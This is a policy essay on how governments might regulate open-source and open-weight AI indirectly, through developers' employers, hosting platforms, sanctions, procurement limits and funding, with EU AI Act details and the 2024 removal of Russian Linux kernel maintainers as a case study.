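# Indirect regulation of open-source AI through employers, hosting platforms, persuasion and safety funding

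## Open AI projects and regulation through intermediaries

Open AI projects publish some or all of the parts of a model so that others can run, study and change it. A government can influence these projects by writing rules for their developers. It can also regulate them indirectly, through the organisations the developers depend on, such as the companies that employ them, the websites that store their files and the agencies that fund their research. Lawyers know indirect regulation best from finance, defamation and copyright, where the law sometimes holds accountants, publishers and internet companies responsible for what other people do. It is attractive for open AI because nobody can withdraw a model once copies are in circulation, and the person who last modified it may live abroad or use a pseudonym.

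### What an open project publishes

Developers build a model by writing code that collects and filters data, feeds the data to a neural network, and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until the outputs are useful. The weights, often billions of numbers, hold the result of training, which is the expensive step. Anyone who has the weights and a little software to run them has a working model. They can also train the model further on data they choose, which is called fine-tuning and takes far less computing than the original training. Fine-tuning usually produces a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying another. People then make derivatives of derivatives, so a popular model soon has many that its original developer neither made nor approved.

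An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter term for AI that comes with enough code, data information and legal permission for others to study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To let people exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must still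 describe where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's standard for open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. Some models are fully open. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

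The difference between releasing a model's weights and releasing its code and data matters for regulation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users need the code and data to reproduce a model, but only the weights to repurpose it. The weights therefore matter most to someone worried about misuse, while someone worried about hidden bias or copied books will care more about the data. Most "open" models are not very open about their data.

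### Who takes part

Large companies supply much of the foundation for open-source AI. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Ostrowski, 2024) traces PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known frameworks for building and training models, to Facebook (now Meta) and Google. Both companies gave their frameworks away, though not purely out of generosity. Mark Zuckerberg has said that publishing PyTorch made it easier for Meta to use ideas that outsiders developed. Firms such as Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia may support open projects simply because they gain when more people use AI.

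Nonprofits and universities also take part, usually with outside funding. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes unusually well-documented models, has received donations from Google, the Mozilla Foundation, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and several sellers of computing power. Chinese companies have become the leading suppliers of the models people run. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026, seven of them built by Chinese developers. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

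There are also many small projects. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, roughly twice as many as a year before, according to Özcan and colleagues. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Few of these are likely to have a compliance department, and many have only one person working on them.

Nearly all open AI projects depend on somebody else. Ostrowski notes that even a project that publishes everything relies on expensive computing services from large technology companies. It also needs somewhere to put its files, and its contributors need an income. An intermediary is a party that open projects depend on and that a regulator can reach.

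### Where direct rules fall short

In February 2023 Meta published the code of its language model LLaMA. About a week later someone leaked the weights, and outside developers began to replicate the model and build on it. No order to Meta could have undone this. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute weights indefinitely, and can cheaply remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A licence that forbids a use is also hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

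A further difficulty is that open models can cross borders. Ostrowski compares them with encryption software, whose spread the United States tried and failed to control in the 1990s. Without an international agreement, Ostrowski expects foreign models to reach the country however it regulates its own developers.

Direct rules can still be useful. Regulators can identify a company that trains a very large model, and they can measure the computing power it uses more easily than they can watch every later use of the model. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes this approach by placing duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language,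 images or video.

The Act partially exempts open models. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, must not charge for it, and must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and usage. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

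| Duty of the provider | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Exempt | Applies |
| Policy on compliance with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
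| Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | No such duty | Applies |

According to *Recital 104* of the Act, the exemption concerns transparency because a model with public weights and documentation is already transparent to some degree, but that transparency is not a good enough reason to exempt it from duties about systemic risk. The exemption does not require developers to release the training data or training code, so a model can count as open source under the Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Act is stricter about licences. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists terms that forfeit the exemption under the Commission's guidelines, including a restriction to research use and a requirement to get a separate licence once a product exceeds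 a certain number of users.

Most people who modify models fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^24. A single graphics card sustaining 10^14 operations a second, a generous assumption for a hobbyist, would need more than 300 years to do that. The threshold relieves small developers, as the Commission says, but it also means that these duties do not reach someone who removes a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

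Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four carve-outs in all, including one for finished AI systems under open licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's disclosure rules. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back any rules already in force, including the chapter on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce that chapter with fines since August 2026.

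### The dispute over development and use

The choice of tools reflects an older disagreement about what the law should target. Some people would regulate only harmful uses, while others would also regulate development and release through licences, tests before publication or compulsory audits.

Ostrowski argues for regulating how AI is used. If someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent, he would have the law pursue whoever made the image, not the nonprofit that published the image generator. Such a rule addresses harms that have happened and holds the people who caused them responsible. Licensing would most burden projects without lawyers. An open developer does not know who its customers are, so it cannot check their identities, and it cannot offer to pay their legal costs as Microsoft has done for users of its AI products. Ostrowski expects licensing to leave a few large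 firms in the market, with less outside scrutiny and the same flaws in every product that relies on the same model. He also doubts that legislators can define the "highly capable" systems they want to license.

The case for going further back, to developers, rests partly on the ordinary principle of accident law that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Developers know their models best, and one change by a developer affects every later user. Ostrowski sets out this argument fairly, but replies that the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost varies from case to case. When criminals use a cloned voice to deceive somebody's family, the company that runs the voice-cloning service may be best placed to stop it. When they use it to deceive a bank, the bank probably is, since it already verifies callers and has only one question to answer. If the service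 runs on an open model, that model's developer may be unable to do anything.

Özcan and colleagues emphasize irreversibility instead. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but deny that this is evidence of safety, because a dangerous capability may be discovered only after the weights are public, when no remedy exists. They propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that the risks are manageable.

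The choice between liability for use and rules about release depends largely on which harms one has in mind. Liability works tolerably well when the harm is limited and the culprit can be found, as with a fraudster who has a bank account, but badly when the harm is so large that no later penalty could make up for it. Rules about release, unlike liability, require a test that distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones in advance, and they will block some valuable releases by mistake. People who accept both points can still disagree about how likely the very large harms are.

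A government can use intermediaries to restrict either the release or the use of open-source AI models. For instance, it can restrict release by making a website refuse certain uploads, or restrict use by telling its own agencies which models they may run.

### When to enlist a third party

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the classic account of when such enlistment makes sense. He analysed liability for private parties who do not commit misconduct themselves but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He gave four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006) applied to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The conditions can also be applied to open software, though they are not always a good fit.

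Regulation through intermediaries is warranted only when the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties fail to deter it. Publishing, under a pseudonym, a derivative model for making sexual images of real people meets both conditions, because even a severe penalty deters very little when the chance of identification is close to zero. If a company ships a dangerous library under its own name, a regulator can fine the company directly, so the second condition is not met.

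The intermediary's own incentives to act as gatekeeper must also be missing or too weak. A site that hosts code already has good reason to remove malware, because malware attacks the site's users and drives them away. It has much less reason to remove a model that harms people who have never heard of the site. A legal duty to remove harmful material would therefore add little for malware, but possibly a lot for such models.

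Kraakman's next requirement is the hardest for open software to meet. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them. GitHub prevents little by deleting a repository if the same files are on a file-sharing network by evening. Zittrain describes a similar case. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. By Zittrain's account, people went on distributing and using that kind of software much as before, because newer systems needed no central company that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask them for programs that they could recall or alter after a user had installed them. That approach would not work for open weights, because a file of numbers has no connection back to its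 author, and a user can strip any such mechanism out of the program that runs it.

Finally, the law must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A site can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file by computing a short fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with a list. But even a slight change to the weights changes the fingerprint. To learn what an unfamiliar model can do, somebody has to run and test it, and a site with hundreds of thousands of models would have to do this repeatedly, often for uploads that almost nobody downloads.

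Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper that must police its clients becomes more suspicious of all of them and more expensive to deal with. The size of this burden depends on the gatekeeper's role. Zittrain recounts Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn away people with easily visible faults, and chaperones, who know their clients well and watch them over time. A hosting platform can be a passable bouncer. An employer that reviews its engineers' contributions is closer to a chaperone, a job that a website with millions of users has no means to do.

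Later writers have objected that this framework considers the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper but hardly anyone else's rights. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, complains that the traditional literature treats the people subject to gatekeepers mainly as sources of misconduct, though they also have rights to free expression, privacy and association. She adds that online roles shift, since a blogger is subject to the blog host's terms but also decides which comments to allow. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into an open project, is in the same position. GitHub can close the maintainer's account, and the maintainer can reject anyone else's code. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees enforcement by private firms as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme gives the firms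 unaccountable power.

Kraakman wrote about liability, but indirect regulation also includes asking, warning, paying and refusing to buy. A government can use any of these to change what open developers do without regulating them directly. A request or a grant needs less justification than a legal duty, because the recipient can decline. The questions about reliability and detection still apply. A request to a platform achieves little if the platform cannot find the models or if their developers can move elsewhere.

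### Estimating what a lever achieves

Those two questions lend themselves to rough arithmetic. Suppose a government wants less of some activity, say the publication of a certain kind of harmful derivative model, and acts through one platform. The share of the activity that it ends is

effect = share passing through the intermediary × share detected × share complied with × share that does not reappear.

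Each factor applies to what is left after the one before it. "Complied with" means that the intermediary, or the developer at its request, does what the rule requires in the detected cases. The last factor accounts for displacement, which occurs when a blocked activity reappears on another platform, in another country or under another name.

In an invented example, the platform hosts 900 of 1,000 harmful models (0.9). It detects 450 of those (0.5) and removes 405 of the ones it detects (0.9). Authors or admirers put 243 of the removed models back online elsewhere, and 162 stay offline (0.4). Platform removal therefore ends 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.162 of the activity, less than a sixth, even though every factor except the last is at least one half.

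The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the weakest factor helps most. In this example, perfect compliance would raise the result only to 0.18, but it would double to 0.32 if 80 per cent of removed models did not return. The factors also affect one another over time. A platform that enforces strictly may lose its worst users to a laxer competitor before it detects anything, and then the first factor falls as the second rises.

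The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly harm to lawful projects. If the platform also hosts 100,000 lawful models and mistakenly removes one in a hundred of them (these numbers are equally invented), it takes down 1,000 lawful models to keep 162 harmful ones offline, and the product is still 0.16. The calculation also treats all models alike, although one with a million downloads matters more than one with ten. It counts a model that reappears on an obscure forum as a complete failure, even though the model may have lost most of its audience in the move. It also omits people who never publish because they expect removal, and the value of delay, which can help if defenders use the time.

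Some levers, such as grants and appeals, block nothing, so the factors have different meanings for them. "Detected" becomes the share of developers the offer or appeal reaches, and "complied with" becomes the share who act on it. The last factor becomes whether the change lasts after the money or attention ends, including in derivative models made by others.

### Four test projects

How the factors come out depends very much on the project. Four imaginary ones cover most of the range.

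A hobbyist known only by a username downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a rented machine to stop it refusing any request, and uploads the result to Hugging Face. The fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so the EU's duties for providers do not apply. No employer or grant is involved. The project depends on the host, whoever rents out the machine, and perhaps other hobbyists' approval.

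The next project is a training library, which is code that thousands of teams use to train models. It contains no weights, so it is not a model under the AI Act. Volunteers from many countries send in improvements, but two US companies employ most of the maintainers to work on the project. These companies could change the project's direction within weeks, but they could not stop anyone from making a fork, a separate copy that others develop independently.

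If a Chinese company releases a near-frontier open-weight model trained with well over 10^25 operations, it must meet all of Europe's duties for systemic risk, even under an open licence, and appoint a representative there. A fine may not deter the company much if it has no European business to lose. American and European regulators can more easily reach the platforms that host copies of the weights and the local firms and agencies that want to run them.

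Lastly, a university group trains a fully open model with 10^24 operations on a public supercomputer and publishes the weights, the code and a full account of the data. If the release counts as placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, the exemption means the group doesn't have to provide technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Everyone involved is easy to find, and the group depends on public grants and salaries, so a funder's conditions would affect it quickly. This project is also the least likely to be hiding anything and has the least money to spare for paperwork.

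## Employers and sponsors of open AI developers

The two companies that pay most of the imaginary training library's maintainers are well placed to act as chaperones in Kraakman's sense. Governments can place duties on employers, forbid dealings with some of them, or press them informally. Governments can do the same to sponsors, the companies and foundations that support a project without employing everyone who works on it.

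### How an employer controls open work

Employers can control the release of code their employees write because they usually own it. Under US copyright law, code that an employee writes within the scope of the job is a "work made for hire", and the employer counts as its author. Under the EU's directive on computer programs, the employer holds the economic rights in programs that employees write as part of their duties, unless a contract provides otherwise. Only the owner can grant an open licence, so an engineer who uploads company code without permission has not validly licensed it, and the company can demand its removal. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers computed by a machine, but companies can usually protect unpublished weights as trade secrets.

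Many large companies own the work their engineers produce and require approval before it is published. The engineer files a request, and a reviewer checks whether the company owns everything in the release, whether it gives away secrets or patents, and which licence to use. Adding a safety question to the request form would take fairly little work, since somebody already reads it.

An employer's approval process cannot always block a paper that has outside co-authors. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and soon left the company. She said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. The paper was published in March 2021 with co-authors from the University of Washington.

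Employers also decide how their staff spend the working day. A company that pays the maintainers largely controls a project, even if anyone may submit code. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, studied three AI libraries that each belonged to one company at the time: Meta's PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and fine-tuning models. Each company employed its library's maintainers, owned the trademark and set the rules for contributions. Companies that contribute to another company's library also direct their own staff. An engineer at one such company told the researchers that his or her employer had clear goals for PyTorch and had narrowed the team's contributions to fit them.

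Some of this influence is hard to see from outside. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 people about open machine-learning software and found that large companies fund it partly to hire its developers and partly for indirect control, for instance over which chips a library supports well. Everyone who uses the library inherits such defaults. Defaults can also improve security, as when PyTorch began in January 2025 to block arbitrary code hidden in model files from running by default, which protected users as soon as they upgraded.

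Sponsors can also withhold computing power. Each proposed change to PyTorch has to pass automated tests. Luca Antiga, who chairs the project's technical council, wrote in a PyTorch Foundation review (2026) that these tests cost more than $1.5 million a month. Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others. Volunteers who forked PyTorch would get the code for free but would need to find the money for testing.

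Finally, a company can stop supporting an open project by moving the maintainers to other work, freezing the repository or putting the next version under a stricter licence. It can't take back what it has already released under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which covers TensorFlow and Transformers and is irrevocable by its terms. Companies are more careful because others may continue from the last open version. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell cite Facebook's failed attempt to change the licence terms of React, a tool for building web interfaces, as a sign that it is hard to force an unpopular change on a public project.

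Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch in September 2022 by donating it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open projects. The PyTorch Foundation pays for hosting and events and keeps business decisions separate from technical ones. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A regulator seeking to influence PyTorch could now approach the foundation or any of these companies.

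### Projects an employee writes at home

Employment contracts often claim more than the work an employee does on the job. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code limits these claims. An employer cannot enforce a clause that takes an invention the employee developed entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The employer may still claim an invention that relates to its business or to its actual or demonstrably anticipated research, or that results from work the employee did for it. In a dispute, the employee has to prove that the protection applies. Several other states, including Washington and Illinois, have similar laws.

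The exception for the employer's business matters a great deal in AI. A hospital accountant who fine-tunes a language model at home on a personal computer will normally keep the rights to it. An engineer at an AI company who does the same may not, because language models are the company's business. At a very large technology firm, it's hard to think of software that is clearly unrelated to the firm's research.

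The section covers "inventions" and does not mention copyright, so ownership of code can also depend on whether writing it was within the scope of the employee's job. US courts consider whether the employee was doing the kind of work the job involves, mostly during working hours and at the workplace, and at least partly to serve the employer. Some companies settle ownership in advance. At Google, employees can ask a committee to give up the company's claim to a personal project.

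Even when an employer owns a spare-time project, ownership gives it the right to intervene but no duty to look for such projects. Most companies have little desire to know about their engineers' hobbies. If a law held companies responsible for those hobbies, the easy response would be to ban the hobbies or monitor staff at home.

### How much open work has an employer behind it

For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every project that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. They identified 72 active projects. Of these, 33 had at least some relevant code online and 5 offered code on request. They found no code for the other 34.

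| Institution | Projects | With open code | Share with open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| Academic institution | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Public corporation | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| No institution | 7 | 5 | 71% |

Four projects had two kinds of institution, so the columns add up to more than 72 and 33. Five of the 33 open projects had no institution. A government could in principle approach the other 28 through an employer or host institution. But academic projects were about twice as likely as corporate ones to publish code, and universities have the least control over what their staff publish.

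The survey is a poor guide to today's open models. It left out deep-learning projects unless they declared general intelligence as their goal, and 53 of the 72 projects had roughly fifteen full-time staff or fewer. For the libraries that most AI developers use, employers matter much more. In the three that Osborne, Ye and colleagues studied, the host company's staff made about 80 per cent of commits (recorded changes to the code) each year up to September 2022. Other companies made 10 to 20 per cent. Volunteers and people whose employer the researchers could not identify made a tenth at most.

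These figures probably overstate the employers' part a little. The researchers dropped contributors with fewer than five commits, and when someone used both a work and a private email address, they credited all of that person's contributions to the company, including any made outside work. More recent evidence also suggests that employers play a large role. *ExecuTorch* (2026), a paper about a PyTorch tool for running models on phones and other devices, sorts its acknowledgements by employer, listing more than thirty people from Meta, a dozen from Samsung and only two independent contributors.

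Models are different from libraries. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found that 89 per cent of the developers had never worked on a model with anyone else on the site. Most of the models hardly matter, since 71 per cent had no downloads in the previous month and 1 per cent accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. Companies such as Meta, Google and Stability AI, the firm behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had built more of the hundred models most used in the site's demonstration apps than anyone else. A rule for employers would miss nearly all the developers on the site but reach many of the models people use.

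The companies' share has since fallen. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from companies received 69 per cent of downloads up to 2022, but 37 per cent in 2025. The share from users with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent, while the share from universities stayed at about 9 per cent.

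This doesn't quite mean that employers have lost half their influence, because the person who uploads a model may not have trained it. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage existing models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads among models created in the latest year. An unaffiliated account may also belong to someone who works in the industry. Osborne, Ding and Kirk report that one individual with five of the hundred most used models was a Stability AI employee. Downloads are also an imperfect measure. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a large firm can download a model once and copy it internally, while automated tests repeatedly download the same small models, but it finds similar trends in other usage data.

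Still, a rule that covered every company and nobody else could directly affect at most roughly 37 per cent of the activity, measured by Hugging Face downloads in 2025. Measured by changes to the three libraries in 2022, the upper limit would be at least 90 per cent.

### Sanctions and the Linux maintainers

The clearest case of a government affecting an open project through employers comes from outside AI. Linux is an open operating system that runs most of the world's servers, including those that train AI models. Hundreds of maintainers look after parts of its core, the kernel. On 18 October 2024, senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman removed eleven Russian programmers from the list of maintainers. According to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*, the only reason given was "various compliance requirements", and the programmers could return if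 they provided "sufficient documentation".

Six days later, after Serge Semin, one of those removed, had complained on the kernel's mailing list that nobody would explain the decision, the kernel maintainer James Bottomley apologised and summarised the project's legal advice in *Re: linux: Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* (Bottomley, 2024). Nobody could be a listed maintainer if their company was on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned parties, was subject to one of its sanctions programmes, or was owned or controlled by a listed company. Semin's employer was on the list. Bottomley said the project could not ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. He hoped that removing the names would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project would not have to remove existing code as well.

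According to www1.ru's *Российских разработчиков ядра Linux лишили руководящих статусов из-за санкций* (2024), the people removed included staff of SberDevices, NetUp, Metrotek and the developer of the Aurora operating system. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* stresses that the rule depended on a maintainer's direct or indirect employer and did not treat all Russian developers as suspect. To return, a maintainer had to show that their employer was not on the sanctions list. The project restored at least one, Abylay Ospan, in early November.

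In January 2025 the Linux Foundation published general guidance, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*. The foundation's *OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration* warns against providing services, which can include collaboration, to a developer who works for a sanctioned party or for a company at least 50 per cent owned by sanctioned parties. Its *Key Points for Developers* explains that if such a developer sends in an unsolicited fix for a memory bug, the maintainers may evaluate, alter and use it, but should not discuss it with the sender or suggest improvements.

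In this case the Linux project, rather than the employers, excluded developers, and whether it had to exclude a developer depended on who employed them. The project complied quickly and almost completely because it depends on people and servers in one country. But the exclusions had little visible effect on the sanctioned companies, which can still download, change and use the kernel and submit fixes. They did lose a recognised role and the chance to discuss their code with the people who accept it.

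Losing maintainers also harmed the project. *projects are left without maintainers* (alison, 2024), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that several drivers had lost their only maintainer. In 2026 the kernel developers removed several drivers for Russia's Baikal processors, and www1.ru's *Linux Kernel Stripped of Support for Russian Baikal Processors* (2026) gives the lack of maintenance as one reason. The drivers might have been removed even without the sanctions against the maintainers, since the main factory had stopped making the chips in 2022 and one driver had never worked properly.

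The same rules would apply to AI software. If the Treasury put a Chinese AI company on its list, American maintainers of PyTorch would have to stop discussing code with its engineers, but copies of the company's models would keep circulating. The effect depends largely on which list a government uses. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on a separate export-control list in 2019, and Huawei still joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023.

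### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has taken a gentler approach with its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024 and sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Open-source developers feared that early drafts would hold them to the same rules as commercial manufacturers, and the Linux Foundation and others lobbied for exemptions. The final text has a special category, the open-source software steward, for organisations other than manufacturers that provide sustained support for specific open-source software intended for commercial use and keep it viable.

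| | Main duties | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, design for security, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software steward | Write and apply a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, report some vulnerabilities and incidents | None |
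| Contributor to a project that someone else is responsible for | None | None |

The steward's policy must encourage secure development and cover how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities. Stewards must give authorities their documentation if the authority gives reasons for its request. To the extent that stewards take part in developing the software, they must report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must also report a severe incident if it affects the systems they provide for development. An authority can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine the steward.

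Only legal persons, such as companies and foundations, can be stewards, so a volunteer working alone cannot be one. The Act does not cover software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company that makes money from an open program will usually count as its manufacturer and have the full duties.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The rest of the Act, including the article on stewards' duties, applies from 11 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of what those duties achieve. The PyTorch Foundation appears to meet the Act's definition of a steward. It is doubtful whether the Act covers a bare file of weights, since it defines software as computer code. Its purpose is also to prevent security flaws rather than harmful uses of a model.

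The Act also makes companies help the projects they use. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This could help a small project more than anything in the stewards' policies, because the project benefits from the work of paid engineers.

### The argument for acting through employers

The case for this lever has five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

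1. Paid staff do most of the open work that others depend on. This was true of the large libraries in 2022 and of many of the most used models, but it is less true of derivative models.
2. Employers can inspect this work before publication, and they have the right to change or stop it. Copyright law and existing approval procedures support this for companies.
3. Regulators can find employers and penalise them. A company with offices and revenue is an easier target than a username.
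4. Employers under pressure will make their releases safer. This is uncertain, because they can also release less.
5. Other people will not supply whatever the employers withhold. This is plausible for a testing system that costs $1.5 million a month, and implausible for a day's fine-tuning.

If all five premises hold, rules for a fairly small number of companies could improve software and models that millions of people use. The premises don't have to hold everywhere, because a government could use employers to improve a training library and another method for hobbyists' models.

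### Objections

Many of the people who worry regulators most, such as hobbyists who upload models stripped of their refusals, have no employer to approach. An engineer who does the same in the evenings under a pseudonym is nearly as hard to reach. A US rule could bind Meta's researchers in Paris through Meta, but it would have little power over engineers at a Chinese company with no American business. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers received 17 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

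Developers also change jobs and take their skills with them. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix helped build Meta's first LLaMA model, then left in 2023 to co-found the French company Mistral, which released an open-weight model within months. California makes such moves easy by refusing to enforce most noncompete agreements. If one company becomes much stricter than its rivals, the engineers who care most about openness may be the first to leave. A rule for all employers in a country would reduce this problem but would not stop people from moving abroad.

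A further objection is that companies may abandon openness instead of making it safer. An open release earns them little directly, and the easiest way to pass a safety review is not to publish. Some companies were already becoming more guarded for their own reasons. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in the period up to 2022 to about 40 per cent in 2025. Nothing suggests that employer rules caused the fall. The lack of fines for stewards is one attempt to keep companies from abandoning openness, though it also gives a reluctant steward less reason to comply. People who think powerful open weights are dangerous may not regard fewer releases as a failure.

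Universities are a harder case because academic freedom limits what they can demand of their staff. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects this freedom. Many American universities leave the copyright in scholarly work to the researchers, and since 1985 US policy has been to keep the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security requires control. The university group in the last of the four test projects could therefore resist an order from its administration not to publish its model's weights. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest review boards for risky research, on which academics would assess one another's projects. Universities already have such boards for experiments on people, but a board for AI research would need members who can judge what a model might do.

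### Pressure from employees

Employees can also influence their employers. Fitzgerald and colleagues, citing the researcher Haydn Belfield, include employee-led initiatives among the ways to govern corporate AI. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let the contract lapse the following year.

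The episode shows a limit of employee pressure when software is open. Employees could make Google stop helping the military, but the tools Google had supplied included some from TensorFlow, a library that the military could still download and use. Google also dropped its commitment on weapons in February 2025.

Employees have the most power when a company would struggle to replace them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, which it did within days. Staff may use this power to push for more caution or less, and for open release as readily as for secrecy. Governments can't direct how staff use it, but they can protect people who speak up. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk.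 Regulators may then hear about a dangerous model before the company publishes the weights, if someone there has noticed the danger.

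## Limits on which open models companies and agencies may use

Employers decide which AI models staff may use at work and what staff may publish. Governments decide which models their own agencies may use, and they can press or order private companies to avoid a particular model. Anyone can still download the weights, but the model loses part of its market, and a developer that needs that market may change its practices.

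### How a limit on users affects the developer

Developers earn nothing directly when someone downloads their weights, so most commercial developers sell something alongside them, such as access to the model on their own servers. Some also charge companies that host the model for others. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in July 2026. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Firms like Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, also publish weights partly to win acceptance overseas, according to a Z.ai product director cited in Uren (2026), *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

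When a government bars its agencies from buying a product, the seller loses one customer, though often a very large one. The government can do this without proving that the seller has done anything wrong. In February 2025, Australia ordered its departments to remove the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices. Such rules have a much wider effect when they also bind suppliers. Since 2020, US agencies have generally been unable to contract with any company that uses Huawei or ZTE telecoms equipment as an essential part of its systems, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the contract. Under a similar rule for AI models, suppliers would have to stop using a restricted model to keep their federal business.

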